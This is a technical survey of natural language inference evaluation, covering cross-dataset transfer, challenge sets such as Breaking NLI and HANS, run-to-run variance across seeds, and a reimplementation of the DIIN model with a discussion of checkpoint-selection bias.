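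*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) gives more recent figures for two small models trained to imitate larger ones on 50,000 MultiNLI examples, plus paraphrases of each example from GPT-4.1-mini. The table compares models trained on MultiNLI.

| Model trained on MultiNLI | MultiNLI matched | SNLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 76.8 | 66.4 | 47.9 |
| BERT-base | 84.0 | 80.4 | 55.0 |
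| RoBERTa-base | 86.5 | 82.8 | 56.6 |
| RoBERTa-base with SWAG | 87.8 | 84.5 | 56.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | 87.4 | 82.7 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 85.6 | 81.7 | not run |

Each improvement in the pretrained models raised the SNLI score by a few points, but the gap between MultiNLI and SNLI has stayed between three and five points. SICK scores have barely changed and are still no better than always answering "neutral". In the other direction, RoBERTa-base trained on SNLI scored 77.3% on matched MultiNLI and 57.1% on SICK. SWAG raised the MultiNLI score to 79.3% and the SICK score by less than 0.1 points.

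Scores on another dataset also vary more between runs. Over the five seeds, RoBERTa trained on SNLI had a standard deviation of 0.26 points on SNLI, 0.57 on matched MultiNLI and 0.77 on SICK. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave one figure for each model, so a gap of a point or two between models in their table may be due to chance.

Work on larger language models also suggests that the meaning of the labels, particularly *neutral*, is a source of difficulty. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), such models do badly on most NLI benchmarks when given only instructions, and much better with a single labelled example in the prompt. One example is too little to improve a model's grasp of English, but it can show how a dataset uses its labels, or merely what form the answer should take.

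*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (Keinan and Tsarfaty, 2026) converts existing Hebrew datasets for other tasks into an NLI dataset with 12,600 test pairs. Fine-tuning on NLI data translated into Hebrew improved weaker models on this test but made the strongest ones worse, mostly on neutral pairs. Presumably the strongest models had little left to learn about Hebrew, so the translated data mainly taught them how another dataset labels neutral pairs.

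A model that transfers well to one dataset may not transfer well to others. Boglioni and colleagues tracked their models' scores on seven other datasets during training and removed the part of each score that accuracy on the training dataset could predict. The remaining variation in scores on two test sets was positively correlated for some models and negatively correlated for others. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7%, no better than guessing, on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

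SNLI and MultiNLI are too alike for testing across them to expose the shortcuts they share. Kannangara and Dutta's DeBERTa model, trained with ordinary imitation and no paraphrases, lost only four points between MultiNLI and SNLI, but it scored 52.3% on HANS, a two-label test in which word overlap often suggests the wrong answer.

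## Test sets built to defeat shortcuts, and 100 training runs of one model

Testing a model on another dataset changes the text, the artifacts and the labelling rules all at once. A researcher who suspects one shortcut can isolate it by writing examples on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. A set of such examples is called a *challenge set*, an analysis set or a stress test. A low score on a challenge set points to a specific fault, but a high score rules out only the fault its designers had in mind.

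### Breaking NLI: replacing one word

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether models know how words relate to each other. It took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar" under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gives an entailment, and replacing "wine" with the narrower "champagne" gives a neutral pair.

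Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data and in the pretrained word vectors that the models start from, so no model could fail because a word was new to it. But some of the words are rare, such as "Portugal", which occurs in a single training example.

A program then removed sentences in which the new word and its neighbour appear side by side fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. This removes sentences about "Michael Syria", for example, which result from replacing "Jordan" with "Syria". For each remaining sentence pair, three crowd workers judged whether the two sentences describe the same event, whether the hypothesis adds information, and whether it is ungrammatical. Their answers determined the label, so nobody wrote a sentence to fit a given label.

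The finished set, usually called Breaking NLI, has 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy on it at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's test set.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The residual-stacked encoder is a sentence encoder with several LSTM layers. The WordNet rule, which involves no training, looks up the two words in WordNet and picks the label based on their relation there.

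| Model | SNLI test, trained on SNLI | Breaking NLI, trained on SNLI | Breaking NLI, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 |
| Residual-stacked encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | not run |
| WordNet rule | not run | 85.8 | – |

KIM, which adds WordNet to ESIM, scores only 0.7 points higher than ESIM on SNLI's test set but 17.9 points higher on Breaking NLI. The SNLI scores therefore barely reflect the difference in how well the two models handle word meanings.

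Always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4% on Breaking NLI, more than any model in the table. The score therefore depends mainly on how often a model recognises a contradiction between two nearly identical sentences. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, but Glockner and colleagues suspect that it relied on the overlap between the sentences rather than recognising the synonyms. They advise against using the set as a main benchmark because it is so unbalanced.

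ESIM's accuracy on a contradiction depended on whether the two words were contrasted in its training data. The table groups the test pairs by how many SNLI training contradictions have the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis.

| Training contradictions with the word pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM accuracy | 40.2 | 70.6 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

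It scored 96.1% on colours, which are common in photo captions, 25.4% on countries and 3.3% on planets. Word vectors probably made this worse, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, even when they exclude each other, as "Mexico" and "Peru" do. DAM, which keeps its word vectors fixed during training, got 46.2% of the contradictions right when the two words' vectors were moderately similar and 20.2% when they were almost the same.

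Pretraining on large amounts of text has since closed this gap. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained eight models on SNLI and MultiNLI together. ESIM averaged 78.5% on Breaking NLI, but the six pretrained transformers, from BERT-base to the larger XLNet, averaged between 95.5% and 97.6%, above the human estimate.

### HANS: three heuristics that usually work

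In SNLI and MultiNLI, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise is usually entailed. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned this pattern instead of how grammar affects entailment. They built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models rely on three versions of this heuristic. In each example in the table, following the heuristic gives "entailment", but the correct label is "non-entailment".

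| Heuristic | What it treats as entailed | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of the premise's words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

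Every grammatical unit is also an unbroken run of words, and every such run is also a case of overlap. McCoy and colleagues kept the three groups separate by excluding any example that fits a narrower heuristic from each broader group.

A program generated all the sentences from templates. Each heuristic has five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 examples per template, HANS has 30,000 pairs. The nouns name people, such as doctors, judges and tourists, and any of them could plausibly do what the verbs describe, so a model cannot find the answer by judging which sentence is more likely. Each verb occurs at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in the constructions the templates use.

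HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in its sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. McCoy and colleagues trained models on MultiNLI's three labels and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

They tested DAM, ESIM, BERT-base and SPINN, a network that builds a sentence's meaning by following its grammatical tree. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

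| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap, heuristic right | Subsequence, heuristic right | Constituent, heuristic right | Overlap, heuristic wrong | Subsequence, heuristic wrong | Constituent, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT-base | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

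Guessing would score 50% in every HANS column. These models scored far lower whenever the heuristic was wrong, because they answered "entailment" to almost everything. An overall HANS score near 50% therefore usually means a model follows the heuristics, so accuracy on the non-entailed half is more informative.

BERT's few successes came from particular constructions. It recognised non-entailment in half of the cases where the hypothesis repeats a clause that follows a word such as "if" or "unless" in the premise, and in 39% of those where two people joined by "and" in the premise become the hypothesis's subject and object. It got no subject-object swaps right, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor".

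People find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they do not make the same mistakes as the models. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 crowd workers for failing simple control questions. The rest averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%).

### Later models on HANS

Fine-tuning a much larger language model on MultiNLI does not remove the problem. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on 1,000 MultiNLI examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.0% on MultiNLI's matched data with two labels, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92.8%. On HANS, both got more than 99% of the entailed pairs right, but Llama got only 39.2% of the non-entailed pairs right and Qwen 45.1%. Adding a plain warning against the three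 heuristics to the training prompts raised Llama's score on the non-entailed pairs to 42.3% and lowered Qwen's to 43.4%.

Models prompted without fine-tuning get mixed results on HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that its 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% without labelled examples in the prompt and 73.2% with several. *Lost in Inference* found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, with larger models doing better. It also found almost no overlap between HANS and the pretraining text of two similar models, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. Google's small Gemma 3 1B scored only 52.3% even with examples in its prompt, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

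The strongest models of 2026 appear to have no published HANS scores, but the trend with size suggests that they would do much better than these models.

### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's BERT results came from one training run. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. Experiments in 2018 had already shown that training order alone can affect scores on standard test sets.

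On MultiNLI's matched development set, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526, some of which have doubtful labels.

Their HANS scores varied widely, most of all on the lexical overlap cases where the heuristic gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on those cases ranged from 5% to 55%. The table breaks these cases down by construction.

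| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
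| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The single run in the original HANS study scored 0% on subject-object swaps, but scores across the 100 runs ranged from 0% to 66%, so that result alone does not show that the model is unable to tell subject from object. The original run also scored 0% on passives, which was typical, because none of the 100 runs got more than 4% of them right.

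Accuracy varied less on the other two heuristics, mostly because it was low in every run. It ranged from 1% to 14% when the subsequence heuristic was wrong and from 3% to 24% when the constituent heuristic was wrong.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

The runs could differ this much because the syntactic rule and the shortcut fit the MultiNLI training data about equally well but give different answers elsewhere. This is called *underdetermination*.

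McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted the MultiNLI training pairs that bear on each heuristic. Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

A model that answered "entailment" for every pair with full overlap would get 261 of 392,702 training pairs wrong, which would lower its training accuracy by 0.07 percentage points. In 133 of these 261 pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right without learning syntax, by learning that a missing negation signals a contradiction.

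MultiNLI's development set can't show which rule a model learned either. If pairs that contradict the shortcut are as rare there as in the training data, only six or seven of its 9,815 examples do so. The best of the 100 runs got about 118 more examples right than the worst.

Gao and colleagues demonstrate underdetermination with an artificial arithmetic task. Each training example has two numbers and an answer, such as 13 and 17 with the answer 15. "Add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit all 200 training examples. For the test input 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave the first rule's answer in 65.3% of test cases and the second rule's in 34.7%. Because the data fit both rules equally well, the split must come from the model and the training procedure.

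In MultiNLI the tie is not exact, and the model's design can break it. ESIM averaged 49.9% on HANS in Zhou and colleagues' ten runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, so it probably learned the shortcut every time. BERT's pretraining gives it more information about syntax, and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen cite evidence that BERT can match verbs to their subjects. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that fine-tuning BERT can produce many solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that the initial weights and data order determine which one a run reaches.

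If models learn the shortcut from their training data, adding examples that contradict it should help. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 new sentence pairs made from the HANS templates to MultiNLI's training data. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. DAM cannot represent word order, so it still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap cases right, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

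A perfect score could mean that BERT had memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the added data. BERT scored 100% on subject-object swaps even when the added data contained none. On passives, it scored 0% on whichever kind was left out, entailed or non-entailed. It had apparently learned another shortcut, giving every passive premise the same label.

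The added data also helped on a different test, in which the hypothesis reverses a comparison such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Ten seeds across many test sets

Zhou and colleagues checked whether such variation is limited to BERT and HANS. They trained each of their eight models with ten random seeds and scored every run on MultiNLI, SNLI and a dozen challenge sets. One of these sets, the numerical part of an earlier stress test, has pairs that require comparing quantities.

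Small test sets naturally give noisier scores than large ones. If a model's errors on different examples were independent, the standard deviation of its accuracy would shrink in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared each challenge set $D$ with MultiNLI's matched development set $M$ using a normalised ratio, where $|D|$ and $|M|$ are the numbers of examples:

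$$\frac{\text{SD}(D)}{\text{SD}(M)}\sqrt{\frac{|D|}{|M|}}$$

The ratio reached 27 for RoBERTa-large on the numerical test, where the standard deviation of its accuracy was 5.25 points, compared with 0.17 on MultiNLI. On HANS, the highest ratio was 18.5, for BERT-large. ESIM's was 0.8, since a model that follows the heuristics in every run gets a stable score. With only ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, so the ratio of 27 could easily be 20 or 35.

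The scores also fluctuated within a single run. Zhou and colleagues saved each model every 500 training steps and found that accuracy on the numerical test could change sharply from one checkpoint to the next, while MultiNLI accuracy rose smoothly. Accuracy on SNLI and on the two halves of MultiNLI rose and fell almost together during training. Researchers normally keep the checkpoint that does best on a standard development set, but accuracy on these standard sets was only weakly related to accuracy on many of the challenge sets.

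Choosing checkpoints on the challenge set itself did not reduce the variation between runs. For BERT-base, Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to choose the checkpoint and the other 20% to test it. This raised the average score from 61.6% to 64.3% but left the standard deviation at about 1.5 points. On the word-overlap part of the stress test, which appends "and true is true" to MultiNLI hypotheses, the same procedure raised the standard deviation from 0.9 to 2.7 points.

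### Splitting the variance

Accuracy can vary between runs because predictions on individual examples change independently, in which case most of the changes cancel out, or because predictions on many examples change together. Zhou and colleagues separated these two sources of variation mathematically.

Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run labels example $i$ correctly and 0 if not. The test set is fixed, and only the random seed changes. With $N$ examples, the accuracy of a run is the average of the $C_i$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of its terms, including each term paired with itself:

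$$\text{Var}(\text{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

A term's covariance with itself is its variance, and every other pair appears twice, so

$$\text{Var}(\text{Acc}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\text{Var}(C_i)}_{\text{single examples}} + \underbrace{\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(C_i, C_j)}_{\text{pairs of examples}}$$

The variance of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is at most $1/4$, so the single-example part is at most $1/(4N)$, which shrinks as the test set grows. The part from pairs need not shrink, because the number of pairs grows with the square of $N$.

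Suppose a test set has 100 nearly identical items, all subject-object swaps with different nouns, and each run has an even chance of getting each item right. Each item has a variance of $0.25$, so the single-example part of the variance in accuracy is $100 \times 0.25 / 100^2 = 0.0025$. If the items were independent, this would be the whole variance, and the standard deviation would be 5 points.

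Now suppose a run either learns the syntactic rule and gets all 100 items right, or learns the shortcut and gets none. The covariance of every pair is also $0.25$, and there are 4,950 pairs, so the second part is $2 \times 4{,}950 \times 0.25 / 100^2 = 0.2475$. The total variance is $0.25$ and the standard deviation is 50 points. The average accuracy is 50% in both cases.

Real items fall between these extremes. If every item has the same probability $p$ of being right and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the formula simplifies to

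$$\text{Var}(\text{Acc}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The table gives the standard deviation in points for $p = 0.5$.

| Correlation between items | 100 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a test set of 10,000 items almost as noisy as one of 100.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how correlated HANS items are. The 100 BERT models averaged 19% on the 1,000 subject-object swaps, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Independent items would have given a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Solving for $\rho$ gives a correlation of about 0.19, which would make the 1,000 swaps only as informative as roughly five independent items for estimating a run-to-run average. The correlation would be higher if some swaps are easier than others.

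Zhou and colleagues measured both parts for BERT-base. The table gives the square root of each, in points. The squares of these two values add up to the square of the total, apart from rounding.

| Test set | Examples | Total | Single examples | Pairs of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SNLI | 9,842 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 (negative) |
| SNLI Hard subset | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
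| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical stress test | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

On HANS and the numerical test, more than 99% of the variance came from covariances between pairs of examples. On SNLI, these covariances were slightly negative, so the total variance was a little smaller than the sum of the individual examples' variances.

The standard deviation of the overall HANS score looks small beside the 17 points for swaps because the overall score averages thirty constructions, and accuracy on many of them hardly varies between runs. Non-entailed overlap cases make up a sixth of HANS, so their 12-point standard deviation adds only about 2 points to the overall figure. The overall score therefore doesn't show most of the differences between runs.

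Zhou and colleagues attribute the covariance to the way programs generate these test sets. In their plot of correlations between HANS examples, examples from the same template form visible blocks. Their comparison of natural and generated tests of reasoning about quantities also fits this explanation. The generated set is larger, with 8,318 examples against 1,384 in the natural set, but BERT-base's standard deviation was 3.47 points on the generated set and 0.66 on the natural one. The generated set overlaps with the numerical stress test, so this comparison is not independent confirmation.

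More varied examples would reduce the covariance, but the uniformity of HANS lets researchers trace a failure to one construction, which a mixture of natural sentences rarely allows. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both parts of the variance and making new challenge sets more diverse while keeping them focused on one skill.

### Varying the pretraining seed

The 100 BERT models shared the same pretrained weights, so their differences came only from fine-tuning. McCoy, Min and Linzen expected more variation if the pretraining were repeated too, which few researchers can afford. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times, varying the initial weights and the order of the pretraining text. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

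On most tasks of GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes MultiNLI, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. Sellam and colleagues' main experiment tests gender bias, not NLI, but the pattern resembles the one on HANS. They trained classifiers on top of each model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, then tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was fairly steady, at 62.6% with a margin of 1.2 points. They measured bias as the correlation between the classifiers' preference for male or female pronouns with each occupation and the real share of men and women in it. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed.

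Sellam and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, who found that pretrained copies of the same architecture differed substantially on HANS and similar stress tests.

Sellam and colleagues also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for judging whether a difference between two training procedures is real. It draws a random sample of the seeds, with repetition allowed, and a separate random sample of the test examples, then recalculates the difference. It repeats this many times. The proportion of repetitions in which the difference favors the other procedure serves as a p-value, a measure of how easily chance could have produced the result.

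They used it to compare two ways of reducing the bias with pronoun-swapped text. One continued the pretraining of existing models on this text, and the other pretrained new models on it from scratch. The new models' correlation was about 0.07 lower.

| What the method resamples | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Test examples only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling both the seeds and the test set showed that the difference could easily be due to chance. Resampling only the seeds would have made it look significant, because that leaves out sampling error in the test set. A comparison has to allow for both sources of uncertainty.

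### What one run can establish

A single score on a challenge set describes one trained model, and another run of the same architecture may score much higher or lower. With a standard deviation of 17 points on subject-object swaps, the average of ten BERT runs would still have a standard error of 5.4 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 72 runs.

One run that scores 66% on swaps is enough to prove that BERT can learn from MultiNLI to reject most of them, but one run that scores 0% does not prove that it can't. The conclusion that BERT fails on passives is much safer, because all 100 runs failed on them.

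The same caution applies to comparisons between architectures. In the original HANS study, SPINN beat BERT by 6% to 4% on non-entailed subsequence cases, a gap no larger than BERT's standard deviation of 2 points on those cases. BERT's lead over ESIM on non-entailed overlap cases is more secure, because the worst of the 100 BERT runs scored 5% and ESIM scored 1%, though the ESIM score also comes from a single run.

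Laboratories get different results even after averaging over seeds. BERT-base with ordinary training averages 52.4% on HANS over three seeds in *UNMASK* (2026), about 57% over McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 runs, and 62.3% over Zhou and colleagues' ten. Zhou and colleagues also trained on SNLI, which may explain part of their higher score. In *UNMASK*, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap cases was 9.5% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, while the 100 runs averaged 28%. Seeds alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the code or the training settings probably contributed.

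## Rebuilding one published model: DIIN

Papers rarely give enough detail to trace why two laboratories got different scores from the same model. The team that reimplemented DIIN, the Densely Interactive Inference Network, was an exception. They listed the mismatches they found and reported the SNLI score after each round of fixes.

Mirakyan, Hambardzumyan and Khachatrian (2018), of the Armenian research group YerevaNN, did this work for a challenge tied to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. According to McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge*, participants picked a paper submitted to the conference and tried to replicate its experiments, often as a course project. The organizers wanted to know which parts of a paper others could reproduce and what resources that took, rather than whether the paper passed or failed. They encouraged participants to use the authors'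 code where it existed. Reimplementing a model from its description was "a higher bar", but it might expose oddities in the code.

Mirakyan and colleagues began writing their own version of DIIN in Keras, a library that runs on top of Google's TensorFlow, without knowing that the original code was already public. The conference reviewed papers anonymously, so the DIIN submission could not link to the code.

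### What they had to build

DIIN compares the two sentences on a grid with one cell for each pair of words. It represents each word with 448 numbers: 300 from a pretrained word vector, 100 computed from the word's spelling, 47 for its part of speech and one to flag an exact match in the other sentence. The model cuts or pads both SNLI sentences to 32 words, so the grid has 32 by 32 cells with 448 values in each. A convolution, a filter that slides over the grid, reduces the 448 values in each cell to 134. The grid then passes through three *dense blocks* of eight convolution layers, where each layer receives the output of every earlier layer in its block. A *transition layer* after each block halves the number of values per cell and shrinks the grid.

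### The sequence of scores

The table lists, in order, the accuracies (%) that Mirakyan and colleagues reported for their own versions. The last column shows how far each is from the 88.0% that Gong and colleagues published.

| Version | SNLI test accuracy | Points below published |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed hyperparameters | 84.48 | 3.5 |
| Hyperparameters supplied by DIIN's authors | 82.21 | 5.8 |
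| Corrected learning rate and DenseNet | 86.38 | 1.6 |
| Two more dropout layers | 86.31 | 1.7 |
| Their own schedule of three optimizers | 87.27 | 0.7 |

*Hyperparameters* are settings that a developer chooses before training. The paper did not give one of these, the size of the character embeddings (vectors that represent single letters), so the team tried several random combinations of settings. Their best model used 55 numbers per letter and 77 filters to combine the letters into a word.

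DIIN's authors then supplied the real values, 8 numbers per letter and 100 filters, and accuracy fell by more than two points, probably because the rest of the program still differed from the original. The team had tried several random settings and found one that suited their faulty version, whereas the correct values had not been chosen to suit it.

Mirakyan and colleagues next noticed that their network had a very different number of parameters from the original, whose code was by then available to them on GitHub. They compared the two programs line by line and found many differences, most of them in the DenseNet part. Fixing these and the learning rate raised accuracy by 4.2 points. The team made all these changes at once, so nobody knows how much each one contributed.

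The two extra dropout layers, which randomly blank out values during training to discourage memorization, changed the result by seven test pairs out of 9,824. The last version did better, reaching 87.27% after 47 passes through the training data. It started with the Adam optimizer (a rule for updating the weights), switched to Adadelta when the loss on the development set stopped improving, and finished with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The team credited the optimizers, but in the same run they also began checking the model every 500 steps instead of once per pass.

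They later improved on this slightly, reaching a best score of 87.34% in YerevaNN's *Reproducing Densely Interactive Inference Network in Keras*, the page that accompanies their code. The released model's filename contains that accuracy to twelve decimal places, which corresponds to exactly 8,580 correct test pairs, so someone had scored that checkpoint on the test set. The team does not explain on the page how they chose it. If they picked the checkpoint with the highest test score, the figure is a little too high.

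Mirakyan and colleagues also ran the original code, which reached 88.28% accuracy on the development set, against the 88.4% that Gong and colleagues report. They have no test score for it because it saved no checkpoints, for reasons they could not identify. The development result is good evidence that the released code performs roughly as reported. It is not evidence of 88% accuracy on the test set, although the team's own development and test scores never differed by much more than half a point.

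### Where the versions differed

| Source of the difference | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Details missing from the paper | Initial weights, maximum word length, size of character embeddings and filters |
| Code that contradicts the paper | No switch to SGD, extra dropout layers, no ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero) after transition convolutions |
| Reimplementers' mistakes | A learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, two transition layers instead of three |
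| Defaults of a framework or borrowed code | TensorFlow's initial weights, a ready-made DenseNet without bias terms and with a different order of operations |
| Model selection | Development-set checks at intervals that shorten as accuracy rises |

The paper and the released code contradict each other most plainly on the switch to SGD. According to the paper, training starts with Adadelta and moves to SGD when accuracy has not improved for 30,000 steps, but the lines that would make the switch are commented out in the released code. Mirakyan and colleagues kept the switch in their version to stay faithful to the paper. The original code came within 0.12 points of the published development score without it, so the switch was probably unnecessary.

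The team may have been wrong to blame themselves for one mistake. They reported using $9 \cdot 10^{-6}$ for the maximum strength of the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, when the correct value was $9 \cdot 10^{-5}$. But Gong and colleagues' paper gives 0.9e-5, which is $9 \cdot 10^{-6}$. If the code uses $9 \cdot 10^{-5}$, as the correction implies, the team copied the paper accurately and the paper's value was too small by a factor of ten.

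DIIN's authors answered all three of the team's questions on OpenReview, the site where the conference publishes submissions and comments. They had used TensorFlow's default weight initialization for every layer. They had limited words to 16 characters and used character filters that covered five letters at a time, as the team had guessed. They added such details to a revision of the paper, but it still confusingly describes the character embeddings as "100D", which seems to be the number of filters, not the size of the embeddings.

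The page for Gong's released code, *Densely Interactive Inference Network*, lists the Python and TensorFlow versions and the command for training on SNLI, but not the accuracy a user should expect from that training.

### Checking the development set more often

Gong and colleagues did not report in their paper how often they checked accuracy on the development set. Their program checks it every 1,000 training steps at first and more often once accuracy is high. Mirakyan and colleagues checked once per pass through the training data, or every 7,849 steps. Over 47 passes, their schedule gives 47 candidate checkpoints, compared with at least 369 for the original schedule.

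More candidates can raise the reported score in two ways. Write the development score of checkpoint $k$ as

$$d_k = a_k + e_k$$

where $a_k$ is its true accuracy on new SNLI pairs and $e_k$ is the luck of this particular development set. Model selection keeps the checkpoint with the highest $d_k$. That checkpoint tends to have a high $a_k$, which is the purpose of the exercise, but it also tends to have a high $e_k$. The more checkpoints compete, the larger the winner's luck is likely to be, even if every $a_k$ is the same.

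A rough calculation shows the size of the second effect. Suppose that any two checkpoints late in training are equally accurate overall but that, on 2% of the 9,842 development pairs, one is right and the other wrong. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.02 / 9842} \approx 0.14 \text{ points},$$

and each checkpoint's own share of luck has a standard deviation of about 0.10. The best of 5 such checkpoints would score 0.12 points too high on average, the best of 20 about 0.19, and the best of 100 about 0.25. Neighbouring checkpoints are more alike than this assumes, so checking twice as often adds less than twice as many independent candidates.

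Selection luck does not carry over to a separate test set. DIIN's published 88.0% is a test score and should be free of it, but the rerun's 88.28% is a development score and includes some. The published model scored 2.6 points above the corrected reimplementation on the development set but only 1.6 points above it on the test set. Selection luck would produce a difference in that direction, but this one-point difference is larger than the calculation predicts, and sampling error may account for much of it.

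The true accuracy $a_k$ also changes during training. The accuracy of Bowman and colleagues' LSTM, for example, moved by up to half a point between successive checks. A developer who checks more often is more likely to save the weights when $a_k$ is high, which improves the saved model's test accuracy. That gain doesn't come from the architecture, because a rival network would also benefit from more frequent checks.

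Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured the combined effect in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-large hundreds of times on each of four language tasks and compared checking the model once at the end of training, once per pass through the training data, and ten times per pass. More frequent checks gave higher expected scores and less variation between runs, and they recommended checking often. But they measured the scores on the same data they had used to pick the checkpoints, so their result cannot separate real improvement from luck.

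Two experiments from 2026 do separate them. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models, mostly on mathematics, and saved between 10 and 31 checkpoints in each of 75 runs. They split the evaluation questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck. Their question sets were much smaller than SNLI's development set, which increases the effect of luck.

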